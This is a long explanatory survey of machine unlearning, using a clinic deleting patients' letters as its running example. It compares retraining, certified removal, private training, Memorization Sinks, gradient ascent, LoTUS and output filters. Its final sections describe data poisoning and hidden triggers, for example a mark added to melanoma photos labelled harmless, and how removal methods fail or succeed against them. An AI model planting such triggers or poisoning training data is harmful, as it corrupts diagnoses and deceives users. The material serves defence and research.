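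Guo and colleagues tested the method on a million photographs of scenes. The model could handle over 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, but its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model. One deletion took 0.48 seconds, while retraining took 124 seconds.

A large network had first turned each photograph into a list of features, and only the linear model on top learned from the deletable data. If that network had also been trained on the clinic's letters, Feldman and Zhang's experiments suggest that correcting the last layer would probably leave most of what the network had memorized in place.

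Guo and colleagues suggest training the earlier layers with differential privacy in that case. At an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy on the house-number photographs, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy, but it supported only ten deletions.

The guarantee does not extend to ordinary neural networks. The derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum, but a neural network's loss can have many, and removing a data point might lead training to a different minimum. The size of the Hessian is another obstacle, since a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that even in simple models, when the number of weights is comparable to the number of data points, removing a single point takes at least two Newton steps if the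 model is to predict well.

Unusual points need the largest corrections. Guo and colleagues found that, among handwritten 3s and 8s, oddly shaped digits needed the largest corrections and typical ones needed very little. The clinic's rare-disease letters would therefore probably use up the budget faster than routine letters.

### Fine-tuning without a guarantee

For most neural networks, that leaves approximate fine-tuning, which trains the finished model a little further. A developer might train on the retain set and hope that the model forgets the rest, train on the marked points with random labels, use gradient ascent to make the model do worse on those points, add noise to the weights, or reset some layers and retrain them. These methods require the finished weights and the forget set, and many also require the retain set. A large part of their appeal is that they require no preparation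 during the original training.

None of these methods has been proven to produce a model close to the retrained reference. A contest at the 2023 NeurIPS conference gave some idea of the gap. Participants had to make 512 versions of a small face-image model match 512 retrained ones. Liu reports that the retrained models scored about 0.19 on the contest's measure, the winning method about 0.12 and simple gradient ascent about 0.06.

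### When the model and the forget set are not enough

Some fine-tuning methods use only the finished model and the forget set, so a developer who no longer has the rest of the data can still use them. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, October 2026) proves that no such method can always work.

Their simplest example is a learner that sets a cut-off on a scale. Suppose a blood test gives values from 0 to 20, and high values indicate illness. The learner puts the cut-off halfway between the highest healthy value and the lowest ill value. Two clinics each have three patients, and in each clinic one ill patient with a value of 1 asks for deletion:

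| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy patient | 0 | 0 |
| Ill patient who asks for deletion | 1 | 1 |
| Other ill patient | 1 | 20 |
| Cut-off before deletion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cut-off after retraining | 0.5 | 10 |

A forget-only method receives a cut-off of 0.5 and a marked patient with a value of 1 from both clinics. It must therefore treat them alike, although the correct cut-off is 0.5 for clinic A and 10 for clinic B. Leaving the cut-off at 0.5 is badly wrong for clinic B, a compromise of 5.25 is wrong for both, and a coin toss between 0.5 and 10 is wrong half the time for each. The clinics differ in the other ill patient's value, which ordinary training discarded because it did not affect the original cut-off.

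The theorem turns this into a lower limit on $\varepsilon$. It measures closeness by Rényi divergence, and a bound on that divergence implies the usual $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ condition. A method could meet such a condition by ignoring its input and always drawing a model from the same distribution. Radić and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, when nobody asks for deletion, the method returns a model close to the one it received. If the clinics' method adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the cut-off, the theorem puts $\varepsilon$ above 34 (for a divergence of order 2), which is too large for a useful guarantee. More noise would permit a smaller $\varepsilon$ but make the cut-off less accurate.

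The problem also arises beyond cut-offs. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier, the right answers can be arbitrarily far apart after a single deletion, so no fixed $\varepsilon$ covers every case. Radić and colleagues also prove that such cases exist for any learner that minimises its number of errors, if a limited number of labelled examples is enough to single out each rule it could learn. They build a forget set large enough to outweigh the other data. The learner then produces the same model whatever the other data are, and those data determine the answer only after the forget set is deleted.

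A model can avoid this problem by storing more information about its training data. Radić and colleagues calculate how much for a simpler learner, which sets the cut-off at the lowest value among the ill patients. There are $N$ possible values and $n$ patients, and each patient's value is drawn at random from that patient's own range of $N/n$ values. The cut-off is one patient's value, so it contains $\log(N/n)$ bits of information about the data.

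Deleting the ill patients with the lowest values moves the cut-off to the lowest value among the ill patients who remain. To handle every request for up to $m$ deletions, the model must contain enough information to find each of the next $m$ values. Each value adds $\log(N/n)$ bits, so the total is on the order of $m \log(N/n)$ bits.

With 16,000 possible values and 1,000 patients, the ordinary model contains 4 bits about its data. A model that can handle any 100 deletions perfectly needs at least 400 bits. If the method may return the wrong cut-off in 10% of cases, the minimum is still about 314 bits. When $m$ is half of $n$, the model can need roughly as much information as the whole dataset contains.

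In an example with ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a line, each category has equally many examples labelled +1 and −1. Every weight in the ordinary model is therefore zero, whether a category has two examples or six. After one +1 example is deleted, the correct weight depends on how many examples the category had. With $\lambda = 1$, it is −1/2 for a category that had two and −1/6 for one that had six. A forget-only method cannot tell which is correct, because the original weight is zero in both cases.

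Removing influence later can therefore require keeping more information now, which conflicts with protecting patients. If the clinic stores the extra information in the model, anyone who obtains the weights also obtains that information. If it keeps the letters in a separate file, it has to guard that file for as long as patients may ask for deletion. A clinic that destroys its letters after training exposes less information but may be unable to remove their influence from the model.

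The result does not apply to SISA or to Guo and colleagues' method, which use the retained data. Forget-only methods can still work if the marked points barely affected the model, if other data can stand in for the retain set, or if the developer accepts a weaker goal than matching the retrained reference. Radić and colleagues have not yet calculated how much information today's large models would have to store.

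### Leaving out points with little influence

If a marked point barely affected the model, the clinic may not need to process it. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues tested this idea on images and text in *When unlearning is free* (December 2025). They ranked every training point by its estimated influence and left the lowest-ranked ones out of the removal work.

They first checked that the model could do without these points by retraining image classifiers without the lowest-ranked images and testing them on those same images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, the best ranking method found about 5,000 images that the retrained model still classified almost as well as before. Because they removed these images together, the test would also detect images that matter only as a group.

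They then ran leading methods from the 2023 contest on the shortened lists. Leaving low-influence points out of both the forget set and the retain set cut the running time by up to about 50%. Shortening only the forget set cut it by an average of 14% for removing a whole class of CIFAR-10 images and 3.5% for removing a subclass of CIFAR-100.

Accuracy and the results of most membership-inference tests changed little. With the contest's winning method on CIFAR-10, one such test was right 50.9% of the time after the full procedure and 50.7% when the 60% of points with the least influence were left out. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The shortcut did about as well as the full approximate method, but neither has a guarantee.

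Ranking the points can take more time than it saves. On one H100, a powerful AI chip, the slowest ranking method took 25,537 seconds (about seven hours) for CIFAR-10 and 152,116 seconds for a dataset of 1.4 million questions. Using the shortened forget set saved about 20 seconds when removing a CIFAR-10 class, so the clinic would need over 1,200 such removals to make up for the seven hours spent ranking. Ranking points by the size of their training gradients takes much less computation, but the developer has to record those gradients during training.

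The shortcut would help the clinic mainly with routine letters. Rare-disease letters have high influence, so the clinic would still have to process nearly all of them. Kleiman and colleagues could likewise leave out fewer points on CIFAR-100, where each class has fewer images and each image matters more. The shortcut also suits influence removal better than identifiability removal, because letters with near-duplicates can have low influence and still be easy to extract.

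### What is feasible for large language models

In a 2025 version of their paper, Bogen and colleagues conclude that exact methods such as SISA are hard to use with large generative models. Developers cannot add them to a model already trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Both exact methods and approximate methods that come with proofs also take a lot of computation at that scale. Most methods for language models are instead designed to suppress outputs.

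Data used for fine-tuning are easier to remove than data used in the original training. If the clinic fine-tuned an existing language model on its 10,000 letters, it could keep a copy of the base model and repeat only the fine-tuning, on the 9,900 retained letters. This removes the marked letters' influence exactly, as long as the base model was not trained on them.

A developer's options therefore depend on what it still has:

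| What the developer has | What it can do | How failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the training data and the money for another run | Retrain, preferably for many requests at once | The new model still reproduces marked text, because the developer missed some copies |
| The base model and all the fine-tuning data | Repeat the fine-tuning without the marked points | The base model alone can already reproduce the marked points |
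| Separate models for each shard, with their data | Retrain the affected models | Accuracy falls, especially on rare cases |
| Only the finished weights and the forget set | Fine-tune further, without a guarantee | The marked information comes back, or the model gets worse at other tasks |

Failure is hardest to notice in the last case, because a model can stop giving the marked answers without having lost the information. Radić and colleagues cite 2026 work showing that methods can look successful when judged by a model's outputs, yet leave its internal representations close to the original or destroy them. Bogen and colleagues add that a user can reintroduce removed knowledge in a prompt, after which the model behaves as if it had never lost it. Liu notes that further training can also undo the removal.

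Even after a full retraining, no one can prove from the weights alone that the developer removed the data. Two different datasets can produce the same model, as the two clinics' cut-offs did. In Liu's example, the points lie on a perfectly straight line, so deleting any one of them leaves the fitted line unchanged. An auditor would therefore need records of the data used in each training run and a way to verify them.

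## Making points unrecoverable while keeping what they taught

If the clinic decides the model may keep what it learned from the marked letters, the clinic needs only identifiability removal. It can prepare before training by limiting how much the model memorizes or by controlling where the model stores memorized details. Without that preparation, the clinic has to repair the finished model or filter its outputs.

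### Differentially private training

At each step, differentially private training computes how each piece of text would shift the weights, shrinks any shift that exceeds a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the total. A pattern that thousands of texts share stands out from the noise because it shifts the weights the same way thousands of times, but the noise usually hides a detail that appears in only one text.

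Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a Google language model with a billion weights using differential privacy from the start. The guarantee is an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They prompted the model with 50-token openings from about a million training samples and detected no case in which it reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. All the non-private Gemma models they tested for comparison reproduced some of the continuations.

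If the clinic had trained its model with a strong enough guarantee, it would have nothing to repair when a patient marked a letter. But VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence, not a document or a person. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate sequence. Under the standard bound, $\varepsilon$ could be as high as 14 for a text that appears seven times.

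Private training leaves a model with less knowledge. VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, while a non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40%.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how often a fact must appear before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With $\varepsilon$ at about 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. With $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, however often they appeared.

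That test used only 30 facts, and noise does less damage when there is more data, so the thresholds would differ elsewhere. But the clinic has only 10,000 letters, while VaultGemma's training spread the noise over batches of about 518,000 sequences, so the noise might still keep the clinic's model from learning the early warning sign in the marked letters.

A private model also makes claims about topics it failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles and had it write about AI topics that were too recent for its original training data. An automated check found that 37.7% of the claims were correct without privacy, 33.8% with $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% with $\varepsilon = 8$. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 8$ produced no measurable gain.

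Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge, so the clinic could start with a model already trained on general medicine and privately fine-tune it on the letters. This would protect the letters, though not the original model's training data, and the model would probably retain little that could be learned only from the letters.

### Memorization Sinks: choosing where the details go

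Differential privacy limits a letter's whole effect on the model, including what it teaches about medicine. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) let the model memorize text, but mostly in neurons that the developer can switch off later. A neuron computes one of the intermediate numbers between a network's input and its output. The method is for text that the model sees repeatedly, which includes all the clinic's letters if training makes several passes through them.

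1. In each layer of the network, the developer makes most neurons shared, so they are active for all text, and puts the rest in a reserved pool. In the small-scale experiments, 70% were shared.
2. The developer gives every document an identifier, for example a hash, which is a code calculated from the document's tokens. An exact copy of the document gets the same identifier.
3. The identifier selects a fixed subset of the pool, such as 30% of it. Whenever the model trains on that document, the subset is active along with the shared neurons, and the rest of the pool is off.
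4. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

The pool has far fewer neurons than there are documents, so each reserved neuron serves many documents, in different combinations.

The method relies on a difference between how a model learns general patterns and how it memorizes details. The model learns patterns such as which symptoms occur together from many letters, so training on one letter reinforces what it learned from the others. The exact wording of one letter isn't reinforced this way. The model learns it when training on that letter and partly forgets it while training on others. In ordinary training, this cycle spreads traces of the wording throughout the network.

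Suppose each step on one letter raises the model's score for the correct next word by 1, and each step on another letter lowers it by 0.01. After 10 steps on the letter and 990 on others, the shared neurons retain a gain of $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$. The letter's reserved neurons are active for only about 30% of the other letters, so they retain $10 - 0.3 \times 9.9$, or about 7. Ghosal and colleagues prove bounds of this form for a simplified network. The letter's wording therefore builds up in its reserved neurons, while general patterns build up in the shared ones, which train on everything.

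The researchers first tried a simpler design, in which repeated text changed only the reserved neurons and other text changed only the general ones. The model learned more slowly because its general neurons could not learn from the repeated text. Switching off the reserved neurons also made the model worse on new text, and the damage grew as training went on. The reserved neurons had been active for every document, so the general neurons had adjusted to them. In Memorization Sinks, each reserved neuron is off for most documents, which keeps the general neurons from depending on it.

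Ghosal and colleagues first tested Memorization Sinks on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They repeated 100 stories 128 times each, among 20,000 that appeared once. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. A model trained with Memorization Sinks, with the pool switched off, had about 66% of the loss that a model would have if it had not memorized them. On new stories, it did about as well as the ordinary model.

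They then trained models with 360 million weights on one billion tokens and models with 1.7 billion weights on two billion. Most of the text came from a general collection, and the repeated text was 5,000 TinyStories. After ordinary training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Switching off the reserved neurons closed at least half of this gap.

Developers can also reduce memorization by de-duplication, which here meant showing the model each story once. De-duplication made the models worse at new stories, because repetition had helped models learn about this kind of text in general. Models trained with Memorization Sinks did about as well on new stories as models trained with ordinary repetition, and at least as well as the de-duplicated models. This is close to what the clinic wants, since the models kept the useful effect of the repeated texts but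 lost much of the memorized wording.

However, the models still predict the repeated stories better than new ones, and membership inference could use this remaining gap to identify the stories as training data. Ghosal and colleagues have not yet tested whether a deliberate attempt to extract the stories would succeed.

The identifiers also have to be consistent across copies of a text. When the researchers gave repeated stories a wrong identifier 10% of the time, the method still worked, but at 50% it was much worse at isolating the memorized text. Near-copies could cause the same problem, because changing a single word changes the hash. If several referral notes quote the same letter, each note gets its own identifier, and the shared neurons could learn the quoted words from all of them. The clinic could reduce this risk by giving all documents about one patient the same identifier.

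Because the developer switches off the whole pool, the clinic wouldn't need to know in advance which letters patients will mark. But if the model learned about an unusual form of the disease from a single letter, that knowledge would probably be stored in reserved neurons too, and the model would lose it even if nobody had asked for the letter's removal.

### Key deletion: storing the details outside the weights

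In *Models Designed to Forget*, Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) present MUNKEY, a method for image classifiers that keeps the details of each training image in a separate memory. The memory has one entry per training image, made up of a key and an exemplar token. A separate network that never changes computes the key, a list of numbers that describes what the image looks like. Training adjusts the exemplar token, another list of numbers, to hold whatever helps to classify that image.

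To classify a new photo of a skin lesion, the model computes the photo's key and finds the entries with the most similar keys. It makes a prediction with each of their tokens and averages the predictions, giving closer matches more weight. To remove a training image, the developer deletes its entry, which requires only the entry's identifier, not the image or its label. The model's weights stay the same.

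This works only if training puts an image's peculiarities in its token and not in the weights. Laguna and colleagues therefore hide either the image or the token in some training steps, so that the model cannot rely entirely on either. In other steps they replace the image's token with the average of its neighbours' tokens, which resembles what the model will have to use once the entry is gone.

They removed random images from two collections and compared each method's model with one of the same design retrained without those images. Each score below is the average difference between the two models, in percentage points, across four measures: accuracy on new, retained and removed images, and a measure of membership inference. Lower scores are better.

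| Collection and share removed | MUNKEY | Best repair of a finished model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions), 10% | 1.27 | 2.93 |
| DermaMNIST, 2% | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.56 | 2.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 2% | 0.38 | 2.45 |

The result for removing 2% of DermaMNIST is effectively a tie, because scores varied by more than a point between runs. Deletion took almost no time, while the repairs took between 23 seconds and about five minutes on DermaMNIST. Preparing for deletion made each training pass about 5% slower.

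Laguna and colleagues judge MUNKEY by how closely it matches retraining, but deleting an entry from its memory does not change the shared weights, so any influence a marked image had on them remains. In the 2% test on DermaMNIST, MUNKEY classified 85.5% of the removed images correctly, compared with 81.4% for the retrained model. The remaining influence may explain this small difference, although variation between runs could account for much of it. When the researchers switched off the memory and tested the weights alone, membership inference did little better than guessing. They describe the separation between memory and weights as a tendency of the design, not a formal guarantee.

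The memory is itself a risk because it amounts to a list of the training images. Someone who obtained it along with the key network could compute the key of a patient's photo and look for a match. Deleting that photo's entry removes the match, but a second photo of the same lesion would have its own entry, which the developer would also have to find and delete. The key network can also leak information about the marked images if it was trained on them. Laguna and colleagues tested a version whose key network was trained only on separate data, and report that this is sufficient. The memory also grows with the dataset, and each prediction takes several runs of the model unless the developer combines the neighbours' tokens first.

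### Gradient ascent and why it overshoots

A clinic that made no preparations before training has to change the finished weights. The most direct way is gradient ascent on the marked letters, which shifts the weights to make each next word in those letters less probable, the opposite of what ordinary training does.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because it minimises $\log p$, which has no lower limit. Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next word. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Each step of ordinary training raises the correct word's score in proportion to $1 - p$, which is only 0.01 when $p$ reaches 0.99, so training slows down as it succeeds. Gradient ascent lowers the score in the same proportion, so it has the strongest effect on words that the model has already stopped predicting.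 When $p$ has fallen to 0.01, $1 - p$ is 0.99.

According to Ren and colleagues, gradient ascent can make a model collapse into incoherent text, and the outcome depends heavily on the settings. It also acts on every word alike. In a sentence about when an author was born, only the name and the year may need removing, but gradient ascent also makes "was born in" less likely. In the clinic's letters, it would suppress ordinary medical phrases along with the patient's details. Taking it too far also makes the marked letters easier to single out.

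Researchers have tried several remedies. One is to train on retained letters at the same time, which gives the combined loss

$$L = L_{\text{ascent}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the retained letters count. The two parts often push the same weights in opposite directions. Other methods apply gradient ascent only to the most heavily memorized texts or the most sensitive words.

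Negative preference optimization reduces the push as the marked text becomes less likely. If $r$ is the text's current probability divided by its original probability, the loss given by Ren and colleagues multiplies the gradient-ascent push by

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less likely. The model deteriorates much more slowly, but the formula still doesn't specify how well it should do on a marked letter.

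### LoTUS: matching the model's performance on unseen data

LoTUS, the method of Spartalis and colleagues for image classifiers, does set such a target. It aims to remove subset-specific information, such as one cat's fur pattern, and to keep global information. Measuring either kind directly would take too much computation, so they use accuracy as a substitute:

$$\text{Acc}(f_{\text{un}}, D_f) = \text{Acc}(f_{\text{orig}}, D_u)$$

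The left side is the accuracy of the model after removal, $f_{\text{un}}$, on the forget set $D_f$. The right side is the accuracy of the original model, $f_{\text{orig}}$, on data it has never seen, $D_u$. The original model cannot have memorized unseen pictures, so it can classify them only with global information. If the marked pictures are of the same kind as the unseen ones, a model that no longer has them memorized should classify them as accurately as the original model classifies the unseen ones.

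To reach the target, the developer trains a copy of the model to imitate the original. On retained pictures, the copy learns the original's answers with their confidence increased. On marked pictures, it learns a less confident version, which the developer makes by dividing the original's scores by a "temperature":

$$\tau = \exp\big(\alpha\,[\text{Acc}(f_{\text{un}}, D_f) - \text{Acc}(f_{\text{orig}}, D_u)]\big)$$

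The best value of $\alpha$ in the tests was 2. Suppose the clinic adapts the method, and its original model is correct on 95% of the marked letters and 80% of letters about new patients with the rare disease. The temperature starts at $\exp(2 \times 0.15)$, or about 1.35, which spreads probability from the favoured diagnosis to the others. When accuracy on the marked letters falls to 80%, the temperature is 1 and the smoothing stops. If accuracy falls further to 70%, the temperature drops to 0.82, which restores some confidence. Spreading probability alone rarely changes which answer ranks first, so LoTUS also adds random noise to the scores.

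The 80% target includes the 18 points that the retrained reference would lack. Spartalis and colleagues present LoTUS as an approximation of retraining, which is reasonable when the retain set teaches the same things as the forget set. When the forget set contains attributable information, as the clinic's does, the target is better suited to identifiability removal.

The clinic would also have to choose its unseen letters carefully. If it used routine letters, on which the model is right 94% of the time, the target would be 94% and the method would remove almost nothing. Spartalis and colleagues found that the unseen data need not be a perfect match, since LoTUS worked about as well on CIFAR-10 with AI-generated pictures of the same kinds of objects.

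LoTUS came closest to the retrained model in most comparisons with eight other methods, using only 30% of the retain set. Removing 10% of TinyImageNet, a collection of 100,000 training pictures, from a model took LoTUS 13 minutes, compared with 229 for retraining. The membership-inference score was 0.76 for both models. But the LoTUS model classified 96% of the removed pictures correctly, compared with 90% for the retrained model. Accuracy on new pictures was also 90%, so LoTUS was about six points above its target. The researchers argue that accuracy is a crude measure and that the LoTUS model's full set of output probabilities was closer to the retrained model's than those of most other methods.

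They also removed 5,000 pictures from a model trained on about 1.2 million, with access to only 45,000 of the retained pictures. Accuracy on those retained pictures stayed at 94%, and the membership-inference score fell from 0.71 to 0.61. One other method lowered that score further, but its accuracy on retained pictures dropped to 77%. They had no retrained model for comparison.

Because the target is an average, the clinic would still have to check the marked letters one by one.

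### Replacing distinctive expressions with generic ones

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a language model continue passages from the Harry Potter books as if it had never been trained on them. They replaced distinctive names and terms with ordinary equivalents and recorded how the model continued the altered text. They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books to find which words this made more likely, and reduced the probability of those words. Then they fine-tuned the original model to give the generic continuations for the real passages.

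This approach avoids the main fault of gradient ascent, because the model learns what to write instead. It also seems to suit the clinic, which could replace a patient's name, village and dates with invented ones and leave the symptoms and diagnosis unchanged.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed that the model appeared unfamiliar with the books on the kind of test Eldan and Russinovich had used. But the model still answered questions about them roughly as well as the original did. It had learned to avoid the distinctive expressions in certain contexts, while much of the knowledge remained. Ren and colleagues classify training on plausible but incorrect answers as suppression for similar reasons. They also describe a later method by Russinovich and a colleague that keeps the text fluent by removing only the memorized next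 word from the model's list of likely words and leaving the other options in proportion.

### Why natural text is hard to remove

Ghosal and colleagues compared two kinds of memorized text to find out why repairs damage a model. In one version of their small experiment, the model memorized 100 stories that each appeared 128 times. In the other, it memorized random strings of tokens attached to 100 stories and repeated equally often. The researchers then used two existing methods to find the neurons most responsible for the memorized text and switched those neurons off.

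One of the methods removed random strings very effectively with little harm to the model, but it removed less of the repeated stories and did more damage. Natural stories resemble the rest of the training data, so the model can memorize them with the same neurons it uses to understand other stories. A random string has nothing in common with other text, so the model has to store it separately.

The researchers also prove, for a simplified network, that ordinary training does not reach a solution that keeps the two separate. Reusing existing features takes smaller changes to the weights than building new ones, and training favours small changes. Evidence from real language models is consistent with this. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises earlier work in which memory of a whole paragraph was spread over many triggers, short sequences of words that help the model recall later parts of the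 text. The model filled in the gaps with its general command of language, so the memory could not be removed by cutting out any single part.

For the clinic, this suggests a patient number is easier to remove than a sentence about the patient's symptoms. It also means testing a removal method on random strings will make the method look more effective than it would be on letters.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, point out that the damage tends to fall on the retained examples most similar to the forget set. Removing toxic comments about a minority group, for example, can change how a model treats harmless comments about the same group. In the clinic's case, the 30 unmarked letters about the rare disease are most at risk. If the model got all 30 wrong after a repair, its accuracy on the 9,900 retained letters would fall by only 0.3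 percentage points, so the clinic should report the model's accuracy separately for those 30 letters and for new patients with the disease.

Restoring the related knowledge can also bring back the marked examples. Cheng and colleagues first trained a model to do badly on the forget set, then tried to repair its accuracy on similar retained examples without changing its average loss on the forget set. The average stayed level, but the model classified more and more of the marked examples correctly, because its loss on some fell almost to zero while its loss on others rose. The researchers then held the whole distribution of losses in place, not just the average. Unlike the clinic, they want the model to do as badly as possible on the forget set, but the clinic would face the same risk if it repaired its model in stages.

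### When an output filter is enough

An output filter can be enough if the clinic only needs to stop people from reading the marked text, and people can use the model only through the clinic's own system. That system must also hide the model's scores for possible next words, since those can reveal text that the filter blocks.

The filter also has to catch near-copies. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that in extraction tests on Google's Gemma 3 models, approximate copies of training text were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones. A filter that looked only for exact matches would have missed most of these copies. Ren and colleagues describe a more flexible design, in which a classifier first checks whether a question concerns the marked data. If it does, the system looks up the most similar marked answer and blocks both its key phrases and words with similar meanings.

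Such a filter can reveal what it is meant to hide. An attacker could type in the first half of a patient's letter and ask the model to continue. If the system refuses only when a letter is marked, the refusal confirms that this letter was in the training data and that someone asked for its removal. The clinic can avoid this by refusing to continue any patient's letter, marked or not.

A filter is not enough if the clinic publishes the model or shares it with other hospitals, or if a rights holder objects to a copy in the weights. Methods that freeze the original weights and add a small module to change the model's behaviour have the same limits, because anyone with the files can remove the module.

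A filter also needs something to compare outputs with, so the clinic would have to keep the marked letters, or at least their key phrases, after a patient has asked it to erase them. Storing just a hash of each letter would avoid this, but the filter could then recognise only exact copies.

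## Making wrong or malicious points harmless

The clinic's model might still recommend a false dosage even if nobody could recover the letter that contained it. Harm removal should therefore be measured separately, by whether the errors or planted behaviour stop, even if someone can still tell that the clinic trained on the letter.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, call this task corrective unlearning and measure it with two numbers. One is the model's accuracy on the inputs that the corruption affects:

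$$\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}} = \Pr[f(x) = y \mid x \in \mathcal{D}_m]$$

Here $f$ is the repaired model, $y$ is the correct answer for input $x$, and $\mathcal{D}_m$ is the set of all affected inputs, including ones that were never in the training data. The repair still fails if the clinic's model replaces the false dosage with another wrong one. The other number is the model's accuracy on all other inputs, which the repair should not lower.

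Removing sound data usually makes a model worse. Removing corrupted data should make it better, at least on the affected inputs.

### Mislabelled points, poisoned points and hidden triggers

Suppose the clinic also trains a model to diagnose skin lesions from photographs. A mislabelled point results from an honest mistake, such as a clerk filing a photograph of a harmless mole as melanoma.

A poisoned point is one that somebody altered on purpose. The attacker may want the model to do badly on all photographs, or only to misdiagnose one particular patient. A poisoned photograph can still have the correct label, because a change to the image that is too faint to notice may be enough for the attack to work.

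A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a form of poisoning that stays inactive until the attacker uses it. For example, an attacker adds a small mark to some photographs of melanoma and labels them harmless. The model then diagnoses ordinary photographs correctly but classifies any lesion with the mark as harmless. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this because the test photographs don't contain the mark.

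### Correcting a point instead of removing it

The photograph of the mole is good, but its label is wrong. If a doctor corrects the label, the clinic can keep the photograph and train on it again. This matters most for rare conditions. If the clinic has 40 photographs of a rare lesion and 15 have the wrong diagnosis, removing those 15 leaves only 25 useful examples, while relabelling them keeps all 40. The goal is then a model trained on all the photographs with correct labels, which may be better than the retrained reference.

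Relabelling does not remove the photograph's influence, so it would not satisfy a patient who had also asked the clinic to stop using the picture.

Goel and colleagues caution that developers often cannot get corrected data. Correcting labels is easiest when there are only two, since knowing that one is wrong reveals the other. They found that a repaired model could classify many of the corrupted training images correctly, and suggest that such a model could help relabel them. The clinic could have the model propose a diagnosis for each photograph and ask a doctor to confirm it.

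A planted trigger isn't worth keeping, because the model learns nothing true from the mark or its link to a false diagnosis. If the clinic still has the original photograph without the mark, it can restore it with the correct label. A forged letter about an invented patient has to be removed entirely. Relabelling can't fix a poisoned photograph whose label was already correct.

### Finding all the corrupted points or only some

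If the clinic finds every corrupted point, which researchers call full discovery, it can retrain on the rest and get a clean model. In partial discovery, it finds only some of them. The others stay in the retain set, so a model retrained on that set would learn the same errors again and is the wrong target for unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues class corrective unlearning as "unlearning" rather than "untraining" because it must also remove the influence of examples that nobody marked.

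In a large dataset, finding only some of the corrupted points is more realistic than finding all of them. Goel and colleagues imagine a developer who carefully checks a random sample and so finds a small but representative share of the corrupted points.

They tested this on image classifiers with two kinds of corruption in the training data. For the trigger test, they added a small pattern to 1% of the training images and gave all of these the same label. For the confusion test, they took half of the images in each of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and swapped their labels. They then gave each removal method a share of the corrupted images, from 10% to 100% in steps of 10%, and tested the resulting models on new images.

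When the developer had found every corrupted image, retraining did best. In the trigger test, however, retraining didn't help until the developer had found more than 80% of the corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the data is 500 images, so finding 80% leaves 100 triggered images among roughly 50,000, which was enough to keep the trigger working. In the confusion test, retraining's results improved steadily as the developer found more of the swapped labels.

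Methods that imitate retraining had the same weakness. Fine-tuning on the retain set and SCRUB both failed on the trigger. SCRUB trains the model to move away from its old answers on the forget set and keep them on the retain set. Randomizing the model's answers on the forget set did badly in both tests, since a random answer is usually wrong too.

One method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), removed the trigger when given only 10% of the corrupted images. It shrinks the weights whose importance to the forget set is unusually high relative to their importance to the retain set. It never trains on the retain set, so it doesn't teach the model the trigger again.

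But SSD did not help with the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights had ratios as high as 800 in the trigger test, while none reached 200 in the confusion test. A trigger seems to depend on a few weights that SSD can find, while confusion between cats and dogs seems to depend on many. SSD also lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points, from 90.5%.

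The results were similar on PCam, a medical dataset of lymph-node tissue scans labeled by whether they show cancer. Retraining failed to remove a trigger until the developer had found most of the corrupted scans, while SSD removed it when few had been found. This time SCRUB also worked, because with only two labels, moving the model away from the wrong label leads it to the right one.

The effect of a small number of wrong labels can also escape notice. When Goel and colleagues swapped fewer labels, they saw no clear effect on new images, but the models still gave wrong answers for the mislabelled training images. A clinic should therefore test its model on both kinds of image, particularly if the people in its training photographs are still its patients.

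The clinic could try to find the remaining corrupted points before repairing anything. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces a model's abnormal behaviour back to the training points responsible, starting from as little as one affected test example. Retraining without those points removed several kinds of poisoning. But Goel and colleagues cite results in learning theory suggesting that a small set of known corrupted points may not be enough to identify the rest if the data are complex and the manipulation is hard to detect.

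### Why a trigger comes back and random mistakes do not

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain these results by the regularity of the corruption, meaning how much the corrupted points have in common. Random labelling mistakes have low regularity, swapped cat and dog labels have medium regularity, and triggered images have high regularity because they all share a pattern and a label.

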